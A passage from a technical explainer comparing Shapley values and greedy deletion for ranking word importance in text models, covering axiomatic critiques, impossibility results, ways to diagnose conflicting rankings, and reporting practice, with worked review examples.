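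An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden word has more reason to prefer Shapley values, because a redundant word can have a leave-one-out score of zero even if the model uses it. But the auditor may still misread Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Kumar and colleagues cite no similar test of greedy deletion, so these findings don't show that it would do better.

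### Do the axioms fit explanation?

Kumar and colleagues question additivity more than any other axiom. It concerns the sum of two games, which often has no obvious meaning. They quote game theorists who call it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the null player axiom.

Without additivity, other divisions become possible, such as giving each null player its own score and splitting the rest equally among the other players. All three words in "great, superb, funny" would then get 4.67. Kumar and colleagues accept that equal splitting would be useless for a linear model, where the sizes of the effects matter, but argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some other models. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and v averages over the missing ones, every incomplete set scores zero, so features of 10, 1 and 1 get 3.3 each.

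Greedy deletion doesn't help here, because removing any of the three features lowers the score from 10 to 0, which makes the first round a three-way tie. The problem comes from v, which gives neither method a way to distinguish the features. Additivity also has a clear meaning for some text scores, such as the log-probability of a response.

*Feature Importance* (2023) objects more broadly that it isn't clear why axioms for a feature's importance should refer to every smaller model. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For a word in a text, it means that adding the word changes the score by 7.2 points on average, over all orders of adding the words. That definition is exact but hard to act on.

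### Choosing a few features to keep

Many analysts select features by keeping those with the highest Shapley values. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use small invented games to argue that the axioms can work against this purpose. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over sets that include ones nobody would select, and the symmetry axiom gives redundant features equal values even when a selector needs only one of them.

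The three-word review has the same problem. Keeping the two words with the highest Shapley values leaves "great, superb", which scores 10, but "great, funny" scores 14.

*MinShap* (2026) illustrates the effect of averaging with a chain of three variables. Each variable after the first is the previous one plus random noise, and the outcome is the third variable plus noise. If the first variable and every noise term have a variance of 1, the three variables individually explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance. Once the third is available, the first two add nothing, but their Shapley values are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the third. The ranking correctly identifies the third variable as the one to keep if only one is kept, but it would be a mistake to keep all three because their values are positive.

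In response, the paper replaces the average with a summary that targets redundancy, such as the smallest marginal contribution. For the chain, this gives 0, 0 and 1, which identifies the one variable needed. But for the review, it gives 0 to "great", 0 to "superb" and 4 to "funny", so an editor who kept only the words above zero would lose 10 points.

Deletion suits selection better because it takes account of what remains, but no uniqueness theorem supports it. Covert and colleagues find that methods that select a set of features have their own versions of symmetry and the null player axiom. If two features have identical marginal contributions and a best set contains only one of them, swapping in the other gives another best set, as with "great, funny" and "superb, funny". An arbitrary choice between synonyms is therefore harmless in a selected set but misleading in a ranking. These conditions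 don't single out one method, and selection has no counterpart to efficiency or additivity.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a stronger claim in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if every feature in it is needed for the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

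One of their classifiers has four features, each either on or off. It returns 1 if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the first three are on, and 0 otherwise, so it returns 0 when all four are on. Keeping features 1, 2 and 3 on guarantees this result whether feature 4 is on or off. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

To calculate Shapley values, let v(S) be the proportion of cases that return 0 when the features in S are on and the others take all possible values equally often:

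| Number of features 1–3 in S | v without feature 4 | v with feature 4 | Change from adding feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8125 | 0.625 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has the same weight, so the Shapley value of feature 4 is the average of the last column, −0.17. All four values must sum to 1 − 0.8125 = 0.1875, which leaves 0.12 for each of the other features. Huang and Marques-Silva score the output 1 instead of the predicted 0, so their values have the same sizes but opposite signs. Feature 4, the irrelevant feature, has the largest value in absolute terms.

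This result depends on ignoring signs. If features are ranked by how much they support the prediction, feature 4 comes last, as it does in both directions of greedy deletion. Its negative value also makes sense, because learning only that feature 4 is on makes an output of 0 less likely. Huang and Marques-Silva reject such readings, arguing that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction.

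Taking signs into account doesn't resolve the problem in another of their examples, where a classifier copies feature 1 when feature 3 is off and feature 2 when feature 3 is on. With all three on, it returns 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 is relevant because it belongs to the second set, but its Shapley value is zero. Adding it to feature 1 lowers v by 0.25, adding it to feature 2 raises v by 0.25, and the two effects cancel. However, its leave-one-out score is also zero, and largest-drop-first ranks it last.

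Huang and Marques-Silva prove that problem cases can be constructed with any number of features, but not that such cases are common. With four on-off features, their proof guarantees that at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible classifiers have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero Shapley value. They describe this kind of bound as loose, so the actual number may be higher.

### Finding minimal sets by deletion

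A deletion procedure can find a minimal sufficient set:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one feature, and check whether any values of the free features can change the prediction.
3. If they can, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once for each of the other features.

For the four-feature classifier, freeing feature 1, 2 or 3 could change the output to 1, so the procedure fixes each of them again. Freeing feature 4 cannot change the output, so it stays free and the result is {1, 2, 3}. One pass is enough because fixing more features can never remove a guarantee, so a feature that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed at the end.

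When there are several minimal sets, the order in which the procedure checks features determines which one it finds. In the classifier that copies feature 1 or feature 2, checking feature 1 first leads to {2, 3}, while checking feature 3 first leads to {1, 2}.

Greedy deletion on text is a much weaker check because it tests only one replacement, such as a mask token, for each missing word. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, five free positions allow about 2 × 10²² texts. Even if a program could check them all, the result might not help rank the words. A free position before "superb" could contain "not", so a guarantee would probably require fixing most of the text, and most words would then count as relevant.

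### Keeping the average and changing the value function

One reply to Huang and Marques-Silva is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so they need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that people have promoted Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence gets a value of zero. It adds that, whatever meaning one gives the values, it is hard to see how it would keep them from misleading users.

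The promise holds if influence means changing v. Feature 4 changes v when added to seven of the eight sets of other features, so its non-zero value doesn't violate the null player axiom. The value misleads only readers who take influence to mean being needed for this prediction, though the critics are right that many will.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the average is at fault because it includes some sets of features that it shouldn't. But a different value function removes the conflict without excluding any sets. Let v(S) be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 then have Shapley values of 1/3 each, and feature 4 has a value of zero. In the copying example, the values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so feature 3 no longer gets zero.

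This works for any classifier. Adding an irrelevant feature never creates a guarantee, so its Shapley value is zero. Adding a relevant feature creates one for at least one set and never destroys one, so its Shapley value is positive. The drawback is that a set that preserves the prediction in 99 per cent of cases scores the same as one that preserves it in none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) instead proposes a separate importance measure that is consistent with feature relevance.

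Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also keep the average. They argue that the uniqueness theorem matters less when researchers can choose among many value functions, which give very different results. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, of which it used only three. When v averaged over patients who shared the known measurements, the seven unused ones still received non-zero Shapley values.

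In an extreme case, each of a patient's ten measurements is unique in the data. Any one of them is then enough to identify the patient and determine the prediction, so all ten get equal Shapley values, regardless of how the model uses them.

Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces each missing feature with a fixed baseline value. For text, the baseline could be a mask token in every position. A feature that the model ignores gets zero under this method. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a new uniqueness theorem whose axioms apply to the model itself. But the method doesn't resolve every complaint. In the four-feature example, with all features off as the baseline, features 1, 2 and 3 each get 0.083 and feature 4 gets −0.25.

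### Objections that also apply to deletion

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice of value function, v, as a dilemma. If v estimates missing features from the ones present, it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Some researchers want this, because a model may discriminate through a stand-in for a protected characteristic, while others consider it a paradox. If v instead breaks the links between features, unused features get zero credit, but the model has to score unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who showed how to exploit this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

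Estimating missing features also makes the ranking depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model adds 6 points for A and 10 for B, and ignores C, which is always identical to B. If v infers B from C, the results are:

| Features listed | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 6, B 10 | A 6, B 10 |
| A, B, C | A 6, B 5, C 5 | A 6, B 0, C 0 |

Listing C moves A from last to first in both the Shapley and largest-drop-first rankings. Smallest-drop-first still puts B or C at the top, depending on how it breaks the tie.

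One proposed remedy changes the average instead of v. Asymmetric Shapley values average over only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, C gets zero and B gets its 10 points back. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about causes, and the causal order of the words in a review is rarely clear.

*Feature Importance* points out that correlation distorts leave-one-out scores as well as Shapley values. *Explainable AI needs formalization* extends the criticism to many other methods, using suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model to use other inputs. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus background noise, and a second sensor only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first uses both, so Shapley values and pixel flipping,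 a deletion test for images, both assign importance to the second sensor. This correctly reflects what the model used, but can mislead someone who wants to know which readings are related to the outcome.

### An impossibility theorem

Users often use an attribution to infer what would happen if a feature changed. Researchers in one clinical-trial study, for instance, concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

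Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, except that the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs replaces the score of an empty text. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the value it would get if it were the only input. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

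Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways the output might respond as one feature varies within a small range, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of accepting the second when that is true. For any test that uses only the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

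A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no such test can beat that trade-off.

The theorem requires continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the small range. The class of models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

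The proof uses the fact that these attributions depend on the model's outputs far from the input being explained. With one feature, the SHAP value is the output at that input minus the average output. Changing the model only away from the input can shift the average enough to produce any desired SHAP value. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls.

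This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is useless for every trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for the problem in small neural networks trained on five tables of data and three image collections, but didn't test any on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images.

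The theorem doesn't directly cover a v in which each word is only present or absent, but simple arithmetic shows a similar gap. These three value functions for a text of two words have the same Shapley values:

| Score of either word alone | Score of both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the two 5s can't tell whether deleting a word would cost 5 points, all 10 or nothing.

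The theorem doesn't apply to greedy deletion because greedy deletion isn't a complete attribution method. Greedy deletion also resembles what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the task precisely and then run the model on the inputs relevant to it. Someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a word can find it by running the model without that word.

Deletion scores have no such advantage for other changes. A review's score with "great" masked doesn't limit what its score could be with "good" in that place, so a user who cares about replacements has to test them. Testing enough of them for a guarantee can take many runs of the model. In one example with ten continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a small local effect with over 90 per cent sensitivity would take roughly 20,000 runs, even if the model's output can't change abruptly.

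## What to do when the two rankings conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a follow-up study, 86 per cent of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to settle the disagreement. The study covered LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. It did not include greedy deletion, but someone with a Shapley ranking and a greedy ranking faces the same choice.

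A conflict between these two rankings has only a few possible causes, and each has its own sign:

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different score, unit or removal rule | The two programs score the same reduced text differently | Use one scoring function for both |
| Sampling noise | Two Shapley runs with different seeds swap the same words | Take more samples or calculate exactly |
| Ties | A word's greedy rank changes under another tie-breaking rule | Treat the tied words as equal |
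| Interaction | A word's drop changes after another word is deleted | Group the words and rerun |

The order of the checks matters because it is a waste of time to look for interactions when the two programs use different removal rules, or to explain a swap that disappears with a new random seed.

### Check that both methods use the same scores

The surest way to rule out a mismatch is to write one function that takes a list of words to keep and returns a score, and have both methods call it. If the rankings come from two existing programs, the analyst can compare the programs' scores on the same few texts: the full text, the empty text, one with a single word missing and one with half the words missing. The scores need to match on more than the full text because the removal rule has no effect until a word is missing.

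Adding up the Shapley values is another way to check whether the two programs use the same value function. Estimates from permutation sampling or KernelSHAP add up to the difference between the full and empty texts' scores, even when the individual values are noisy. If they add up to 11 but the greedy program's scores for the full and empty texts differ by 14, the value functions are different, and taking more samples won't fix the mismatch.

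Sorting Shapley values by absolute value can also create a false conflict, so the analyst should sort them from most positive to most negative before comparing them with a greedy ranking.

### Test for noise in the Shapley ranking

For a text of 12 words or fewer, exact Shapley values require at most 4,096 scores and have no sampling noise. For a longer text, the simplest test for sampling noise is to repeat the estimate with a new seed. If the two Shapley rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the greedy ranking, noise could explain the whole conflict.

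A more precise test gives each word a range of possible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, developed such a method for importance averaged over many inputs. They start from a table with one row per input and one column per feature. For a single text, each row can instead be one sampled order of the words, with each word's credit in that order. This is an adaptation that they didn't test, but the rows are still independent, as the method requires. The steps are:

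1. For every pair of words, subtract one column from the other, row by row.
2. Use a paired t-test in each direction to check whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero.
3. Apply Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are many tests.
4. Set each word's best possible rank to 1 plus the number of words that the tests place above it.
5. Set its worst possible rank to the total number of words minus the number that the tests place below it.

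If the t-tests are valid and the error rate is 5 per cent, then at least 95 per cent of the time every range contains its word's true rank. When the program follows each order with its reverse, the two orders aren't independent, so the average of the two should form one row.

In the review "great, superb, funny", the credit for "great" is 10 or 0, depending on the order, and the credit for "funny" is always 4. A typical run with 25 orders can't separate any of the words, so each has a range of ranks from 1 to 3. A typical run with 400 orders gives "great" and "superb" a range of 1 to 2 and puts "funny" at exactly 3. Largest-drop-first ranks "funny" first, so after 400 orders, but not after 25, the analyst can be confident that the conflict is real.

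The correction becomes severe for longer texts, since 20 words require 380 tests. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this correction by testing the top word against all the others, then the next word against those below it, and stopping at the first failure. This gives the number of top ranks the analyst can trust. They didn't test text, but on a dataset of credit applicants with 20 features, their method generally confirmed more ranks than the one with Holm's correction. It still couldn't confirm the top feature at the 5 per cent level for over a quarter of the applicants tested.

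They also estimate how many samples each of two words needs before a test can separate them:

samples per word = 1.96² × (variance of i's credits + variance of j's credits) / (φ(i) − φ(j))²

The 1.96 corresponds to an error rate of 5 per cent. For "great" and "funny", the variances are 25 and 0 and the values differ by 1, so each word needs about 96 samples. For "great" and "superb", the true difference is zero, so no number of samples is enough. The formula assumes that the program samples separately for each word.

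Sampling until a test succeeds produces false results more often than the stated error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker address this by using a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks, or by discarding the old samples for the two words and drawing new ones.

### Test for ties in the greedy ranking

The analyst should run greedy deletion twice, deleting the earlier of any tied words in the first run and the later in the second. Near-ties also need checking, so the program should record the difference in score between the word it deleted and the runner-up in every round. If that difference is smaller than the variation between repeated scores of the same text, the analyst should also try deleting the runner-up.

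Near-ties matter more if the model's scores may shift slightly, for example after an update. Lin and colleagues derive limits on how far attributions can move when the scores change. One limit is based on the total change across all subsets, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes. For 20 words, leave-one-out scores can move by at most 4.6 times this total, and Shapley values by at most 0.32 times. The limits differ because a Shapley value averages over many scores, while a leave-one-out score uses only two. If the analyst knows only the largest change in any single score, the limit for both methods is 8.9 times that change. Shapley values are therefore safer against small, scattered changes, but not against every possible change. These limits don't cover the later rounds of greedy deletion.

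### Measure the conflict

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of words that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. In the three-word review, "great" and "superb" have the highest Shapley values, and largest-drop-first ranks "funny" and "great" highest, so the overlap is 1/2 when k is 2. It is 0 when k is 1, and it must be 1 when k is 3 because both lists then contain all three words.

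This measure ignores the order inside the top k and everything below it, and it depends heavily on k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence, and that the cutoff at a fixed k can fall between two words with nearly equal scores. They choose k for each text by counting the tokens that score above both neighbours and above the average. In their tests on DistilBERT, this raised agreement for two gradient methods compared with a small fixed k, but not compared with a fixed k above 5. A greedy ranking has no scores of this kind, so reporting the overlap for several values of k is simpler.

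Two random rankings of n words have, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k words in common. Krishna and colleagues tested a recurrent network on news texts with k set to 11, a quarter of the average text length, so an overlap of 0.25 would be no better than chance. The highest overlap they mention for this network is 0.61, between two gradient methods. When they also required a word to have the same position in both lists, most pairs of methods scored under 0.1.

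Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, τ is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows, so a τ of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80 per cent of the pairs. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses a version in which a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. The Shapley ranking of the three-word review has one tied pair, and largest-drop-first reverses the other two, so τ is −2/3.

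*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) measures agreement between text explanations by calculating τ over all the tokens in each text and averaging it over many texts. This gives a swap between two unimportant words the same weight as a swap between the top two. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives the word "great" a score of 1.00 and another gives it 0.80. Both give every other word 0.06 or less, but they rank those words in opposite orders. As a result, τ is −0.43 even though the methods agree about the only word that matters.

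Unimportant words can also make τ too high. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares two rankings of 75 search systems and finds a τ of 0.89, which falls to 0.84 without the 15 worst systems. Those systems were easy to tell from the rest, so they added many pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Filler words can raise τ in the same way if both methods reliably put them at the bottom.

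Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks and is 0.99 for the Rashomon sentence. It doesn't suit a greedy ranking, which has no scores on a comparable scale. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them also thought that importance values from different methods weren't directly comparable. A better option here is to calculate τ twice, once over all the words and once over only those that either method puts in its top k.

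### Find the interacting words

If the conflict survives these checks, the cause is an interaction. The second difference shows how strongly two words interact in the full text:

second difference of i and j = v(all) − v(without i) − v(without j) + v(without both)

For "great" and "superb", the result is 14 − 14 − 14 + 4 = −10. A negative result is a sign of redundancy, because removing both words lowers the score by more than the two separate drops added together, while a positive result is a sign of complementarity. For "great" and "funny", the result is 14 − 14 − 10 + 10 = 0, which is a sign of neither.

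That zero is consistent with the dispute over the order of "great" and "funny". An interaction between two words adds equally to both of their Shapley values, and equally to both of their drops while both remain in the text, so it can't put one above the other. The disagreement must come from an interaction with some other word, in this case "superb". The analyst should therefore test each disputed word against all the other words in the text.

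Testing every pair in a 20-word text takes 211 scores, the same number as greedy deletion. Testing only two disputed words against the rest takes 37 pair removals, since the first round of greedy deletion has already scored the single removals. Some second differences need no new scores because they can be calculated from the record of a greedy run. If the method deletes i first, the second difference of i and j is j's drop in the first round minus its drop in the second. For example, smallest-drop-first deletes "great", and the drop for "superb" then rises from 0 to 10, so their second difference is 0 − 10 = −10.

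The test covers a pair only while all the other words are present, so it can give zero for two words that do interact. In "great, superb, excellent, funny", any one of the three synonyms is enough for the full 10 points. Removing "great", "superb" or both leaves the score at 14, so their second difference is 14 − 14 − 14 + 14 = 0. With "excellent" already removed, the same calculation gives −10.

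One remedy is to follow the drops through the whole smallest-drop-first run, where the drop for the last remaining synonym jumps from 0 to 10. Another is to repeat the test on versions of the text with some other words randomly removed. If the model samples its responses, the analyst should also retest the largest second differences with new responses, because each second difference combines four noisy scores and a few of the 190 pairs will have large ones by chance.

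### Group the words and rerun

The next step is to treat the interacting words as one unit that the program keeps or removes together. With "great" and "superb" as one unit, the review has four versions, which score 0, 10, 4 and 14. The Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores are both 10 for the pair and 4 for "funny". Both greedy directions also rank the pair first, so the rankings no longer conflict.

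The two rankings always agree when there are only two units, so agreement is weak evidence that the grouping is right. It is better evidence if each unit's Shapley value matches its leave-one-out score. For a longer text, the analyst can also remove random sets of units and check whether the Shapley values of the remaining units, added to the score of the empty text, predict the new score. Large errors mean that some words in different groups interact.

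A quicker way to choose groups is to use grammar. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) split sentence pairs into short phrases, such as noun and verb phrases, and compared six attribution methods on DistilBERT. The methods often chose different words from the same phrase, so comparing phrases instead of words removed many of the differences. Grouping by phrase suits words that interact with their neighbours, but it would not group two synonyms at opposite ends of a review, which can cause just as much conflict.

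#### When grouping fails

Grouping only some of the synonyms in a text can create a conflict between the two rankings. In "great, superb, excellent, funny", the Shapley ranking and largest-drop-first both put "funny" first. If the analyst groups only "great" and "superb", the Shapley values become 5 for the group, 5 for "excellent" and 4 for "funny", so "funny" falls to last in the Shapley ranking but stays first in largest-drop-first. The analyst has to group all three synonyms to avoid this.

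Overlapping interactions are harder to handle. Take "not funny or clever", and suppose that the score measures support for a negative verdict. "Funny" and "clever" each score −4 alone, and each shares a dividend of 8 with "not", so the full text scores 8. These are the results of three groupings:

| Units | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| "not funny", "clever" | 8, 0 |
| "not clever", "funny" | 8, 0 |
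| "not funny clever" | 8 |

The two adjectives have the same role, but the grouping determines which one appears to have no effect. Putting all three words into one unit avoids this arbitrary choice but leaves nothing to rank. A long review can have the same problem if each sentence repeats or qualifies something in another, because the groups keep merging until one contains most of the text. In such cases, the analyst should stop grouping and report the interactions, which in the three-word example are 8 for "not" with "funny" and 8 for "not" with "clever".

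### Match the ranking to the question

Grouping words explains a conflict between the two rankings, but which ranking to use for the individual words depends on what the reader wants to do.

Smallest-drop-first is the natural choice for finding a short text that preserves the output. Largest-drop-first suits someone who is looking for words whose loss changes the output, will delete them one at a time, and wants a large effect from each deletion. A wider search is better for finding these words if the number of deletions is known in advance.

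Shapley values are the right choice for dividing credit. But if a word helps in some contexts and hurts in others, no single rank can describe its effect, so the reader needs interaction scores, such as second differences or dividends.

### A longer review

One example is the review "Great cast, superb music, never dull, funny but long". The score measures support for a positive verdict, and the empty text scores 0. "Great" and "superb" are partly redundant, with a shared dividend of −6. "Never" and "dull" are complementary, with a shared dividend of 10. There are no other interactions, and the full text scores 15.8.

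| Word | Score alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | Largest-drop-first rank | Smallest-drop-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| cast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| superb | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| music | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 7 |
| never | −1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| dull | −5 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| funny | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| long | −2 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 9 |

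All the methods use the same value function, and the Shapley values sum to 15.8, as they should. Nine words have only 512 subsets, so the values are exact and sampling noise can't be why the rankings disagree.

"Great" and "superb" tie in both greedy runs. The tie-breaking rule used here deletes the earlier word first, so "great" is deleted before "superb". Reversing the rule swaps their ranks and doesn't change any others. Smallest-drop-first ranks "superb" first and "great" fifth, but this gap is no reason to prefer "superb".

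**Size of the conflict.** The last column of this table includes only the words that either ranking puts in its top three:

| Rankings compared | Top-3 overlap | τ, all words | τ, top words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley and largest-drop-first | 2/3 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Shapley and smallest-drop-first | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Largest-drop-first and smallest-drop-first | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The Shapley and largest-drop-first rankings mostly disagree about the top words. Over all nine words, the Shapley ranking looks closest to largest-drop-first, but much of that agreement comes from "cast", "music" and "but", which both methods rank below the important words.

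Of the 36 pairs of words to test for interactions, only two have a nonzero second difference. It is 15.8 − 13.8 − 13.8 + 5.8 = −6 for "great" and "superb", and 15.8 − 6.8 − 10.8 + 11.8 = 10 for "never" and "dull".

If "great" and "superb" are treated as one unit and "never" and "dull" as another, each unit's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score: 10 for "great" and "superb" together, 4 for "never dull", 3 for "funny", 0.4 for "cast", 0.3 for "music", 0.1 for "but" and −2 for "long". Every method then ranks the seven units in this order.

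The three original rankings still measure different things about the single words. Suppose an editor wants the shortest version that scores at least 15. Smallest-drop-first finds "superb, never dull, funny", which has four words and scores exactly 15. The four words with the highest Shapley values are "great", "superb", "never" and "funny", which score only 12 because "never" appears without "dull".

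Suppose someone wants to lower the score as much as possible by deleting one word. Largest-drop-first correctly picks "never", which takes the score from 15.8 to 6.8. Deleting "great", which ties for first in the Shapley ranking, leaves 13.8. With three deletions, largest-drop-first removes "never", "funny" and "great" and reaches 1.8. The best of all 84 sets of three is "never", "great" and "superb", which brings the score down to −3.2. These are also the three words with the highest Shapley values, but that isn't guaranteed for other texts.

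The Shapley column is the right choice for dividing the 15.8 points among the words, but it needs a note about "dull". This word lowers the score by 5 points without "never" and raises it by 5 points with "never", so its Shapley value of zero does not mean that the model ignored it. "Dull" ranks eighth by Shapley value, ninth in largest-drop-first and third in smallest-drop-first. The interaction score of 10 for "never dull" is more informative than any of these positions.

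### What to report with a ranking

A reader can check a ranking, or compare it with another one, only if the report on it includes:

- the model, the score and its scale, the unit of removal and the removal rule;
- the scores of the full and empty texts;
- for Shapley values, the estimator, the number of samples, the range of possible ranks for each word, and whether the order takes account of signs;
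- for greedy deletion, the direction, the score after each deletion, the tie-breaking rule and any near-ties;
- the largest second differences, with the context in which the analyst measured them;
- any groups, and how the analyst chose them;
- for a comparison of two rankings, the overlap at several values of k, τ over all words and over the top words, and a list of the important words that changed places;
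- the question that the ranking is meant to answer.
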